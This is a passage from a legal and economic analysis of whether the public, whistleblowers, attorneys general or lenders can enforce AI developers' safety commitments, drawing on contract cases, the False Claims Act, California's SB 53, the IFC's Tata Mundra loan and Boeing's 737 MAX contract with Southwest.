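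This distinction favors the public more in an AI case than it favored Moch. A developer that releases a model after it fails a safety test has released something dangerous, much like a carmaker that sells a car with a defective wheel, and Cardozo had earlier held a carmaker liable to a driver it had no contract with. A promise to watch for misuse after the release looks more like the promise to supply the hydrants, because somebody else starts the harm and the developer fails to stop it.

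Some judges would find a duty to the public where Cardozo found none, even in a case about hydrants. In *Doyle v. South Pittsburgh Water Co.* (1964), a house burned down near at least five hydrants, none of which worked. The owners alleged that the water company had let the hydrants freeze. Pennsylvania's highest court reasoned that once the hydrants were in the ground, the company owed people living nearby reasonable care under the general law, whatever its contract provided. It distinguished *Moch* as a complaint about a broken contract. By the Pennsylvania court's reasoning, a developer that sets up a system to catch misuse and then neglects it might be liable to the victims.

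### Clinics that overpaid for medicines

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the outsiders to the contract had a much stronger claim than Moch but also lost.

Medicaid is the American health programme for people on low incomes. Drug companies that want it to pay for their products must sell medicines at a discount to certain hospitals and clinics, most of which serve the poor. Section 340B of a federal health statute caps these prices, and each company agrees to the cap by signing a standard contract with the Department of Health and Human Services.

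Santa Clara County, California, which ran several of these facilities, sued Astra and eight other drug companies for allegedly charging more than the cap. The contracts named such facilities as the buyers who would get the discount. The loss on each sale was the price minus the cap, so nobody could object that the liability was unlimited.

There was also good evidence that the government enforced the cap poorly. The department's inspector general had found that the agency running the programme lacked the oversight and authority to make companies comply. The inspector general also estimated that the facilities overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. The Ninth Circuit, which decided the Wal-Mart case, let the county's suit go ahead partly because the suit would reduce the government's enforcement burden.

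The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. The county had conceded that the statute gave clinics no right to sue. The contract only repeated the statute's price cap, on a form that the department wrote and the companies couldn't negotiate. A suit on the contract was therefore in effect a suit on the statute, and allowing the clinics to bring it would have defeated Congress's choice not to let them sue.

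The Court also wanted one body to stay in control, because thousands of clinics could have sued in different courts and obtained conflicting rulings about how to calculate the same prices. Those prices also determined the rebates that companies paid to the states under Medicaid, so a ruling about clinics could disrupt a much larger programme. Congress had also ordered the department to keep companies' price data confidential, which suggested that it didn't expect clinics to sue over those prices. When reports of poor enforcement came out, Congress responded in 2010 by giving the agency powers to audit companies, require refunds and impose civil penalties, rather than by allowing clinics to sue.

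This reasoning depends on the contract copying a statute, so it would not cover a safety term that an agency had negotiated with an AI developer without a statute behind it. The Court expressly left open whether an agency may authorise outsiders to enforce its contracts. Without that authorisation, outsiders would still have to overcome a general presumption that they may not enforce the contract.

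### Section 313 and the case for it

The Restatement, which supplies the intended beneficiary test, has a separate rule for government contracts in section 313. A company that promises a government to serve the public isn't liable to members of the public for consequential damages, such as the value of a burned warehouse, unless one of two things is true:

- The contract provides for that liability.
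- The government would itself be liable to the injured person, and a direct suit against the company fits both the contract and the law behind it.

In the Restatement's example of a contract that passes, a builder promises a city that it will construct a subway and directly pay anyone hurt by the work.

Courts have stretched this into a presumption that members of the public can't sue unless the parties intended to let them, even if the contract was meant to benefit them. The California Supreme Court took this approach in *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), where companies had promised the federal government that they would provide jobs for unemployed local residents and hadn't done so. The residents lost because nothing in the contracts made the companies liable to them.

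A case about cable television shows how strong the presumption can be. After a snowstorm in October 2011, customers in Massachusetts sued their cable company, Charter, for credit for the days they lost service. Charter's contract with the local government promised that credit to any customer cut off for 24 hours or more. Kayatta (2014), in *Cooper v. Charter Communications Entertainments I, LLC*, accepted that the promise seemed meant for the customers and resembled the subway example. Their contract claim still failed because the contract had its own enforcement procedure, which required the municipality to notify Charter, wait thirty days and hold a public hearing before seeking a remedy. Customers who wanted the contract enforced would have to put political pressure on their local government.

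Two of the three main arguments for the presumption are in *Moch*. The first is that liability to the whole public could be enormous. A town with 200 hydrants would have paid the Rensselaer company $8,500 a year, which wouldn't buy much insurance against the loss of a warehouse district. The second is that companies would charge governments more to cover this liability, and taxpayers would end up paying the difference. The third argument, from *Astra*, is that private suits would take away the government's ability to enforce its contracts consistently.

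Consistent enforcement matters for AI contracts. An agency may have a good reason to waive a safety term, such as finding that the required test is faulty. If a hundred residents could each ask a different court to block the release anyway, a single ruling against the developer would be enough to stop it.

### The case against a special rule

*Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that courts should drop the heightened standard. It responds to the fear of unlimited liability by arguing that private contracts raise the same fear. When a supplier delivers a part late, the manufacturer may in turn deliver late to many shops, and the supplier's liability would be enormous if every shop could sue. Courts handle this with the ordinary test for beneficiaries, so it isn't clear why governments need a stricter one.

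The note also questions Cardozo's point that the city owed Moch nothing. The $300 Holly owed Lawrence in *Lawrence v. Fox* was apparently a gambling debt, which New York's courts wouldn't have made Holly pay, yet they let Lawrence sue Fox for it. If so, the exception for outsiders has created new legal liabilities from the beginning.

But the note's best argument is that a government's motives can change. A government may want a promise when it signs because some group of voters is watching, and later give way to a more powerful group that would rather forget it. In one of the note's examples, a property developer promised the federal housing department to reserve 40% of a building for subsidised tenants, then cut the share to 20%. The people who had applied for those homes had no remedy. The presumption is hardest on outsiders when the government has stopped caring about the promise, which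 is when they most need to sue.

This also affects the argument about prices. Companies that expect a government not to enforce its contracts can bid less than the work would cost, win the contract, and then fail to do the work. Some of the extra cost of letting the public sue would therefore be the cost of doing the work properly. Similarly, an AI developer that expects an agency to overlook breaches can agree to a strict safety term at very little expense.

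The note proposes that courts ask who stands to gain from the contract, whether the outsider has any other remedy, and what kind of remedy the outsider wants. The last question is important for AI because damages grow with the number of victims, while an order to delay a release burdens the developer equally whether one person asks for it or a million do. Fear of unlimited liability is therefore a poor reason to refuse such an order, and section 313's specific bar covers only damages. The developer could still face a hundred separate lawsuits, though sending them all to one court would solve most of that problem.

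### Whistleblowers who sue for the government

The False Claims Act offers a partial way around the presumption. Congress passed it in 1863, after contractors had cheated the government during the Civil War. Anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the federal government owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private people, called *relators*, can sue in the government's name, and if they win they usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money. They don't need to be beneficiaries of the contract, because the claim belongs to the government.

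Suppose a federal agency pays a developer $50 million for a model, under a contract that requires a safety test before each update. The developer skips a test, hides this and sends its invoice. An engineer who knows about it could sue. If the court treated the whole $50 million as lost, the developer would owe at least $150 million, and the engineer could receive $22.5 million or more. That reward avoids the free-rider problem by giving one person a large financial reason to enforce a term that protects everybody. It doesn't compensate anyone the untested update hurt.

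The leading case on hidden breaches concerns Yarushka Rivera, a Massachusetts teenager who received counselling through Medicaid at a clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. In 2009 she reacted badly to a drug prescribed by a nurse whom the clinic had presented as a psychiatrist and who had no authority to prescribe unsupervised. She later died of a seizure, aged 17. Her mother and stepfather learned from a counsellor at the clinic that few of its staff were properly licensed. Only one of the five people who had treated her was. The parents sued under the False Claims Act, and the federal government declined to join them.

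In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously accepted the parents' basic theory. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular kinds of therapy and staff. Those bills could be fraudulent half-truths if they didn't disclose that the staff were unqualified, even if the government had not labelled the licensing rules a condition of payment. Justia's *United States, ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Services, Inc* (2016) reports that an appeals court then let the parents' claim proceed.

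However, the breach must be *material*, meaning that it would tend to affect the government's decision to pay. Government lawyers had argued for a much looser standard. Under it, if a health contract required American-made staplers, a clinic that hid its foreign staplers could be liable for fraud, even if the government routinely paid such bills knowing about the staplers. The Court rejected that standard. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing about a violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement isn't material. Regularly paying the same type of claim despite known violations is also strong evidence.

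If the agency in the example finds out about the skipped test and pays anyway, the engineer's case becomes much weaker. If the agency habitually pays AI suppliers that skip tests, a developer can cite that record in its defense. The Act is therefore useful against breaches the government doesn't know about, but much less useful against breaches it tolerates.

Continued payment after a breach doesn't prove that the safety term was immaterial. The agency might be paying only because it can't replace the service, or it might have heard a rumour of the breach without knowing that it happened. An agency could help future whistleblowers by consistently refusing to pay when suppliers break a safety term, because those refusals are evidence that the term is material. But an agency that did this would already be enforcing the term. The government can also take over a whistleblower's case and settle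 it, so it keeps a good deal of control if it is determined to use it.

### Replacing the promisee with an attorney general

A legislature can avoid relying on a reluctant promisee by making the safety measure a legal duty and choosing someone else to enforce it. In the cable case, the customers lost their contract claim but could proceed with one under a Massachusetts consumer protection statute. Kayatta explained that companies and municipalities may decide who can enforce their contracts, but can't take away a right to sue that the legislature has given consumers.

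California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework. Breaking a promise that used to be voluntary, like xAI's honesty threshold in 2025, can now lead to a lawsuit even if no lender or customer asked for the promise.

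Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. This is still better than relying on an agency that buys the model, because the Attorney General doesn't need the product and has no contract to renegotiate. A lender's waiver doesn't affect the state's claim. But if the Attorney General does nothing, the public is in much the same position as the clinics in *Astra*. Writing "the developer will follow its SB 53 framework" into a loan or a government contract might not help, since a court could treat an outsider's claim as an attempt to bypass the legislature's choice of enforcer.

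California's current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 during an investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public.

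The SB 53 penalty is small compared with what a developer might gain. To cancel out the $500 million head start in the worked example, the Attorney General would have to prove 500 separate violations at the maximum rate. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even that would be only 2% of the head start. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

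SB 53 also has no equivalent of the relator. Whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that they can obtain only injunctions and lawyers' fees. The engineer who could have received $22.5 million under the False Claims Act would get no share of an SB 53 penalty. Amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly's analysis.

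New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act lets the state's attorney general sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on these terms with legislators when she signed the act in December 2025, and they were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

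Congress could still stop the states from enforcing these laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Safety terms in private contracts would probably survive, because ordinary contract law isn't aimed at AI. If the federal government then enforced its own rules weakly, the public would again depend on lenders, investors and customers to enforce those terms.

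## A development lender's safety conditions at the Tata Mundra power plant

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, has more reason than most lenders to enforce safety terms. It exists to promote development, it has 184 member countries, and it makes borrowers promise to protect the people who live near their projects. In 2011, fishing communities in western India complained that the Tata Mundra power plant, which IFC had financed, was harming them. IFC sent inspectors and arranged studies, but there is no sign that it used the remedies in its loan agreement.

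### The loan and its conditions

In April 2008 IFC agreed to lend $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power Limited (CGPL), a subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power. CGPL was building a coal-fired plant of about 4,000 megawatts near the port of Mundra in Gujarat. The loan covered about 11% of the plant's estimated $4.14 billion cost. IFC paid the first instalment that December, and the plant reached full capacity in March 2013.

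The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Position on IFC Investment in Coastal Gujarat Power Limited* (2008) supported the loan because the regions of India the plant would serve were short of power by up to 19%, though it found IFC's environmental case "less compelling". IFC put the project in its highest risk category, partly because the cooling system might harm marine life and fishing.

The loan agreement therefore contained several safety terms, which CAO (2013) describes in an audit of the loan. (CAO is the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, an independent office that handles complaints about IFC's projects.) CGPL promised to:

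- follow IFC's Performance Standards, which cover matters such as displaced people and biodiversity, as well as Indian environmental law
- carry out a 14-point action plan, which included restoring livelihoods and modelling the effects of the channels that carried cooling water in and out
- meet World Bank pollution guidelines from 1998 and 2007, the older of which barred any net increase in soot and sulphur dioxide where the air was already bad

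If a borrower breaks such promises, IFC can declare a default, stop paying out the loan, cancel it or demand immediate repayment, according to a court filing by EarthRights International (2020), whose lawyers represented the local people. The filing also cites IFC's public warning that it might cancel a loan to a Honduran company over similar commitments. But IFC's policy gave it wide discretion. It would first work with the borrower to fix the problem "to the extent feasible", and would use its remedies "when appropriate".

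### What the auditors found

A fishworkers' association called MASS filed the complaint. Its members included Muslim families who spend eight or nine months a year in settlements on the shore, close to the plant's cooling channels. The association said the plant had displaced people, blocked access to fishing and fish-drying sites, polluted the air and damaged fish stocks. Farmers later added that salt water had leaked from the intake channel into the groundwater and made it unfit for drinking or irrigation.

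CAO examines whether IFC has followed its own policies, but it can't order anyone to act. Its audit found that nobody had collected the information needed to tell how much damage the plant had done, and it didn't measure the damage itself. CGPL's studies had no baseline data on the families living on the shore, and its resettlement plan stated that there were "no local fishing activities" in the waters directly in front of the site. IFC argued that the plant couldn't have displaced anyone, because the settlements were "essentially temporary" and more families were living there than before. CAO wasn't persuaded, because satellite images suggested that the channels had taken up land used for dwellings and for drying fish.

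The clearest failure concerned air pollution. Data from before the loan showed that the area was polluted enough for the 1998 limit to apply, and from May 2009 CGPL's own consultant reported that pollution exceeded both Indian and IFC standards. IFC replied that it had preferred the 2007 guidelines, which were "already in vogue". But CAO found that the loan agreement required CGPL to meet both sets. By ignoring the stricter set, IFC gave CGPL much the same benefit as a waiver, and CGPL didn't have to ask or pay for it.

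IFC's staff had visited the project at least nine times since it committed to the loan, and CAO acknowledged that they had done more work than IFC's procedures required. But when they reviewed CGPL's annual environmental reports for four years, they made only one request of the company, which was for more information. CGPL's commitments were also hard to check. One of the annual reports described most provisions of its environmental plan as "too generic to be actually implemented and tracked".

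According to CAO, IFC's team didn't treat the fishers' concerns as possible breaches because it trusted the company and thought the project was going well. A lender doesn't have to decide whether to enforce a covenant unless it concludes that there has been a breach. CAO did credit IFC with using its influence before the loan to bring the plant's overall emissions within IFC's guidelines. IFC may still have had some of that influence when the fishers complained, because eleven days later its staff were exchanging emails about clearing a payment to CGPL.

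### What followed

In November 2013 IFC published a ten-point plan under which CGPL would commission studies of air quality, fish catches and coastal wildlife, and deal with any harm they revealed. IFC (2014) defended the loan as part of a wider programme to meet India's demand for electricity. CAO replied in January 2015 that its findings required an approach that was "rapid, participatory and expressly remedial", and in 2017 it again found IFC's response insufficient. The Asian Development Bank had also lent to the project. Its own review panel found that it had broken its safeguard policies, and reported in 2018 that significant gaps remained.

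CGPL repaid IFC ahead of schedule in September 2018, and IFC took no further action on the audit. Most of the promised studies were complete by then. CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) still judged IFC's response inadequate, but CAO closed the case because IFC no longer had a commercial relationship with the company. CAO's team had visited that March and seen serious coastal erosion near the outfall and coal dust around the plant. It thought most of the complaints probably resulted from the combined effects of industry around Mundra, which includes another large coal plant and one of India's biggest private ports, but that several were likely due to the plant IFC had financed.

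So a borrower doesn't have to comply with a covenant, or even negotiate a waiver, if it can afford to repay the loan. The plant kept running after 2018, but IFC had lost its contractual power to demand changes.

### *Jam v. IFC*

In 2015 a group of fishers and farmers, including Budha Ismail Jam, joined MASS and a village government in suing IFC in Washington for negligence, negligent supervision, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. According to Harrison (2016), in *IFC claims "absolute immunity" to avoid justice*, they wanted compensation and an order requiring IFC, as the promisee, to enforce the parts of the loan agreement that protected local communities.

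In their contract claim, the plaintiffs argued that they were third-party beneficiaries of the loan agreement. IFC (2015) answered that English law governed the agreement and that a clause in it barred non-parties from enforcing any term, including under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. The Act allows such exclusions. Even without the clause, the claim would have faced the same difficulty as the one against Wal-Mart, because CGPL, not IFC, had made the environmental promises.

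IFC also denied that it was responsible for what CGPL did. It cited American cases holding that a lender is liable for a borrower's conduct only if it takes "actual, participatory and total control". In one of them, even a veto over all of the borrower's spending wasn't enough. The plaintiffs replied, in a brief by EarthRights International (2019), that they were suing IFC for its own negligence in making a harmful project possible and then failing to limit the damage. If IFC's test is right, a lender is safest when it doesn't enforce its covenants, because each intervention is evidence of control. Merely enforcing a safety test would fall far short of total control, but a lender's lawyers might still prefer to avoid any risk of liability.

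No court ruled on either defence, because the litigation was about whether IFC could be sued at all. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case because a 1945 American statute gave international organisations almost complete immunity. IFC's charter allows lawsuits in broad terms, but earlier decisions had limited this to suits that would help IFC do its work, such as those by business partners who might otherwise refuse to deal with it. The fishers had no commercial relationship with IFC, so they couldn't use this exception. It allowed suits by parties with enough bargaining power to make IFC keep its promises, but not by people living beside its projects.

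The plaintiffs lost an appeal in 2017 but won in the Supreme Court in February 2019. The Court held, by seven votes to one, that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which excludes some commercial activity in the United States (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). Justice Breyer dissented and would have kept the broader immunity because of the "risk of untoward consequences" (Howe 2019, *Opinion analysis*).

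The district court dismissed the case again in February 2020, because the complaint was at its core about what had happened at the plant in India. That August it refused to let the plaintiffs amend the complaint. An appeals court agreed in July 2021 that IFC's lending decisions in the United States were not the core, or "gravamen", of the claims, according to Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune From Suit* (2021). The Supreme Court declined in 2022 to hear the case a second time.

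The courts therefore decided only that IFC was immune from this suit. They did not decide whether CGPL broke its covenants, whether IFC supervised it carelessly, whether the plant caused the plaintiffs' losses, or whether outsiders could enforce the loan agreement. CAO's findings support part of the claim about supervision, but they concern IFC's policies rather than its legal duties.

CAO finished a draft of its third report in early 2019 but held it back during the case. The Centre for Financial Accountability argues that the report could have been crucial evidence of IFC's inaction. It probably wouldn't have changed the result, since evidence of bad supervision has little bearing on where the conduct at the core of a complaint took place. There is also a reason to keep CAO's work out of court. In *Declaration of Leslie Sturtevant*, IFC's deputy general counsel warned that borrowers would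 be far less willing to cooperate with CAO if its findings could become the basis of a lawsuit (Sturtevant, 2019).

### Why a lender may leave such a covenant unused

CAO blamed misplaced confidence, and nothing in its audit shows that IFC avoided enforcing its conditions to protect its money. But a lender that had recognised a breach at Mundra would have had good financial reasons to overlook it.

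CGPL could repay its lenders only by selling electricity, which it had contracted to do for 25 years. Declaring a default could have interrupted construction and alarmed the other lenders, and a half-built power plant is poor security for a loan. Milder enforcement would have been expensive too. CAO's 2025 report identifies a cooling system that reuses its water as one of the two most important remedies, and rebuilding the cooling system would have left CGPL with less money to repay its debts.

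The damage to the fishers cost IFC almost nothing, and falling fish catches didn't threaten its stake in the borrower (V in the promisee's inequality). CGPL repaid the whole loan ahead of schedule, so the project went well by an ordinary lender's standards.

A lender that cares about the fishers may also hesitate to call in the loan because doing so ends its influence over the borrower. If IFC had called in its $450 million and CGPL had replaced the money, perhaps with a loan from a bank that set no environmental conditions, IFC would have had no further say over the plant. The threat to call in a loan works best on a borrower that can't replace the money, which is probably why IFC achieved more before it lent than afterwards.

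### Making the lender pay for the harm

Shavell suggested making lenders pay for harm to other people, which could give them a reason to enforce safety terms they might otherwise ignore. But full lender liability can make accidents more likely, as Rohan Pitchford showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995). A liable lender charges more for the loan, which leaves the owner with less to lose in an accident and so less reason to prevent one.

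Suppose an owner with no other assets borrows $90 million to build a plant that will earn $200 million if there is no accident. An accident would destroy the plant, leave the lender unpaid and do $180 million of harm to the neighbours. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% by taking care, but the effort would cost the owner the equivalent of $9 million. Lenders compete, so they charge just enough to break even on average.

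If the lender isn't liable and expects the owner to take care, it needs a repayment of $100 million, which it will receive 90% of the time. The owner keeps the other $100 million if there is no accident. Taking care makes that outcome 10 percentage points more likely, which is worth $10 million to the owner, who therefore spends the $9 million.

If the lender is liable for all the harm, it expects to pay $18 million in damages even when the owner takes care, so it needs a repayment of $120 million. That leaves the owner with $80 million. Taking care is then worth only $8 million to the owner, which is less than it costs, so the owner stops. The chance of an accident doubles to 20%, and a lender that expects this will charge $157.5 million to cover the higher risk.

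| Lender's liability | Repayment | Owner keeps if nothing goes wrong | Owner takes care? | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | Yes | 10% |
| $45 million | $105 million | $95 million | Yes | 10% |
| $180 million, and the lender can't observe care | $157.5 million | $42.5 million | No | 20% |
| $180 million, and the lender can require care and check it | $120 million | $80 million | Yes | 10% |

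Partial liability avoids the problem in this example. If the lender owes $45 million, the neighbours recover a quarter of their losses and the owner still takes care. The owner keeps taking care as long as the lender's liability is below $90 million.

The last row is closer to Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont's argument in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997). They found that full liability works well when the lender has full information about the borrower, because the lender can then make care a condition of the loan. Partial liability is better when the borrower can hide its efforts or its profits. In the example, the owner would gladly accept inspections, since they cut the repayment from $157.5 million to $120 million.

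Full liability also gives the lender a stronger reason to enforce the condition. If the owner secretly stops taking care, the lender's expected loss rises by $10 million if it has no liability and by $30 million if it is fully liable, because a fully liable lender risks $180 million in damages as well as the $120 million repayment.

IFC told the court in *Jam* that lawsuits like this one would discourage it from lending in developing countries. The example shows how that could happen. If an accident would do $400 million of harm and the lender couldn't observe the borrower's care, the lender would need a repayment of $212.5 million, which is more than the plant could earn. Nobody would fund the plant, even though with proper care its benefits would exceed its costs, including the expected harm, by $41 million. But IFC could observe its borrower better than the lender in the example can, because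 it received regular reports from a consultant and its staff visited often. CAO doubted that the reports were good enough to monitor CGPL properly, but liability would have given IFC a strong reason to demand better ones.

### Loans to AI developers

None of the AI loans described earlier has a known covenant about model safety.

Judging by Mundra, a lender that did ask for a safety promise should settle the details before paying out any money. A named test with a pass mark would be much easier to check than CGPL's action plan. The lender would also need to get the promise from the AI developer itself. If it lends to a separate company that builds and owns a data centre, the developer that rents the computers hasn't promised the lender anything.

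Early repayment could be a bigger problem with AI developers than it was at Mundra. Anthropic's cash in October 2026 was about a hundred times Eagle Point's loan towards its Texas data centre. A developer with that much cash could repay such a loan as soon as a safety covenant threatened to delay a valuable release, unless the loan agreement prevented it. A covenant has more force against a startup that couldn't borrow the money elsewhere.

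Pitchford's problem would also mainly affect startups. In the earlier example of a developer that wants to release a model after a failed test, a lender that was fully liable and able to pay would charge about $1 billion extra. That is roughly a third of the value of a $3 billion startup, so the charge could seriously weaken its owners' interest in avoiding a catastrophe. It is only about 0.1% of the value of a developer worth as much as Anthropic. But the larger developer could avoid the charge by using its own cash or selling shares, and then no liable lender would have a reason to inspect its models.

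## Boeing's price promise to Southwest and what customers bargain for

IFC's loan agreement for the Mundra plant contained safety terms that IFC did not use. Other contracts discourage precautions by making a supplier pay if it takes them. Boeing signed such a contract in December 2011 with Southwest Airlines, the American launch customer for its new 737 MAX. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots couldn't fly it interchangeably with the previous model, the 737 NG.

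Two MAX planes later crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which traces how Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training affected the plane's design and what Boeing told people about it.

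### The size of the promise

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, would decide how much extra training NG pilots needed before they flew the MAX. Boeing wanted nothing above "Level B", which pilots can complete on a computer. If the FAA required a simulator, or more than ten hours of training, Boeing also had to reimburse Southwest's direct training expenses beyond ten hours.

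The $1 million payments alone could have added up to a lot.

| Aircraft counted | Number | Boeing would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest's MAX fleet in March 2019 | 34 | $34 million |
| Fleet plus firm orders | 280 | $280 million |
| Fleet, firm orders and options | 395 | $395 million |

The committee's figure of "nearly $400 million" comes from the last row. It is a maximum, because Southwest didn't have to buy the optional planes. The committee also assumed that a simulator requirement would trigger the payments. Boeing might have disputed this, since a pilot who had finished a simulator course could presumably fly both models. But the promise applied if pilots couldn't switch "due to any reason", so Southwest would have had a good claim at least until its pilots finished the training.

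In January 2020 Southwest had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators. If each simulator could handle ten pilots a day, the airline would have needed about eleven months to train them all.

### What Boeing disclosed about MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't report this to the FAA.

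In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, emailed senior colleagues about the programme's main risks. One was that pilots might need more than 16 hours of Level B training, partly because adding MCAS had led to a change in the autopilot. About two weeks later several employees met to discuss MCAS. According to an email summarising the meeting, certification and training could become more demanding "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function".

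Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as an addition to an existing system. In May 2015 the FAA group responsible for training requirements listed six other systems that might call for more training, but not MCAS. It thought at least one of the six would need a full simulator. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 and gave it much more power over the plane, but the group didn't learn of this until after the Lion Air crash. Pilots didn't hear about it either. According to the committee's report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual hours after the redesign won approval, and the FAA agreed.

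The FAA provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016. Its final estimate was that pilots could finish the course in about two hours.

By then Boeing had been advertising this outcome for years. In March 2014 an employee worried that some new cockpit alerts might require more than Level B training, when Boeing had already told "all our customers" that Level B would be enough. Slides for Ethiopian Airlines that month repeated the claim, with a small note that it was "pending 737 MAX certification". A press release in July repeated it without the note. Boeing also decided not to install a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that estimates a plane's speed from other data, partly because of cost and the fear that it would require simulator training.

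### How much of this was the contract's doing?

The committee blamed the crashes on a combination of failures, including bad technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, management's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the FAA. Its report shows that Boeing badly wanted to avoid requiring simulator training and that this affected what it built and disclosed. There is weaker evidence that the Southwest contract caused any particular decision.

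Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told investigators that they had taken no part in negotiating the contract and were largely unaware of it. They had an interest in saying so, but Teal's 2013 training target fits their account. His target was 16 hours, while Boeing's liability to Southwest began after ten. An engineer working from the contract would probably have used the lower number.

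Boeing would have wanted Level B even without the clause, because it was selling the MAX to many airlines on that basis. In a 2015 memo, the FAA group wrote that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers. Leverkuhn acknowledged that if Boeing had missed its target, the "larger impact" would have been compensating airlines "in some manner". The Southwest clause probably added to a financial incentive Boeing already had.

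It is also uncertain whether more disclosure would have prevented the crashes. The committee concludes only that knowing about the redesign "may have altered" the FAA group's assessment. But there is some evidence that better-prepared pilots could have coped. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane flew with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor responsible, and they landed safely.

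### Why a customer would want such a term

Southwest wanted to fly its existing routes with its existing pilots at lower cost. If pilots needed simulator training for the new plane, Southwest would face higher costs and disrupted schedules, so it had good reason to ask Boeing to bear that risk. The contract therefore penalised a precaution, even if nobody at Southwest wanted a less safe plane.

Suppose a crash would cost a manufacturer $20 billion, and a precaution costs $50 million. Taking the precaution is profitable if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 0.25 percentage points. If a contract also requires the manufacturer to pay a customer $395 million for taking the precaution, the threshold rises to about 2.2 points. The contract therefore makes the precaution unprofitable if it lowers the chance of a crash by an amount between those two figures.

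There is a reasonable case for making the manufacturer pay something for retraining pilots, since a manufacturer that never bears that cost may design planes that need a lot of retraining. Keeping two models similar can also help safety, because pilots who switch between them are probably less likely to confuse the controls. But a manufacturer that pays for retraining bears the full cost of the precaution and only part of the harm it would prevent, because much of that harm falls on passengers and their families.

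The trigger for payment made this worse. Boeing would owe money if someone, most likely the FAA, decided that pilots needed more training, regardless of how hard the MAX actually was to fly. The FAA based its decision largely on information from Boeing, so Boeing could reduce its expected bill either by making the plane simpler to fly or by making it look simpler.

### But airlines lose from crashes too

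An airline whose plane crashes loses employees, an expensive aircraft and many future passengers. Southwest also had 34 planes it couldn't use while the MAX was grounded. It seems odd that such a customer would agree to a term that discouraged training.

Part of the answer is that Southwest signed in 2011, before anyone could know what MCAS would become. It probably also relied on the FAA to demand whatever training was necessary. If the FAA could be relied on to do that, the clause settled only who would pay for the training, and Southwest had no reason to think the clause might influence what the FAA required.

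Even if Southwest had seen the risk, the promise may have been worth more to it than the added crash risk would cost. Suppose Southwest expected a one-in-five chance that the FAA would require simulators. The promise was then worth an average of $56 million across 280 aircraft. If the clause raised the chance of a Southwest crash by 0.1 percentage points, and a crash would cost the airline $5 billion, the expected loss was $5 million. (These probabilities and the cost of a crash are invented.) The lender in the earlier example waived its safety term because of the same comparison.

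Southwest's calculation would also leave out passengers on other airlines, including those on the two planes that crashed. Boeing sold essentially the same plane around the world, so an incentive created by one customer's contract affected people flying with airlines that had never seen that contract.

At least one airline considered requiring its pilots to train in a simulator. This was in June 2017, soon after the FAA certified the MAX, and Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, talked the airline out of it. Forkner later boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". So an airline's fear of a crash can make it ask for precautions that its supplier doesn't want, but this airline backed down without knowing what Boeing knew about MCAS. In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

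### What large AI customers are asking for

Companies that buy AI models also care a lot about price. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* reports that big customers are renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to push for larger yearly commitments, and some of these customers are resisting.

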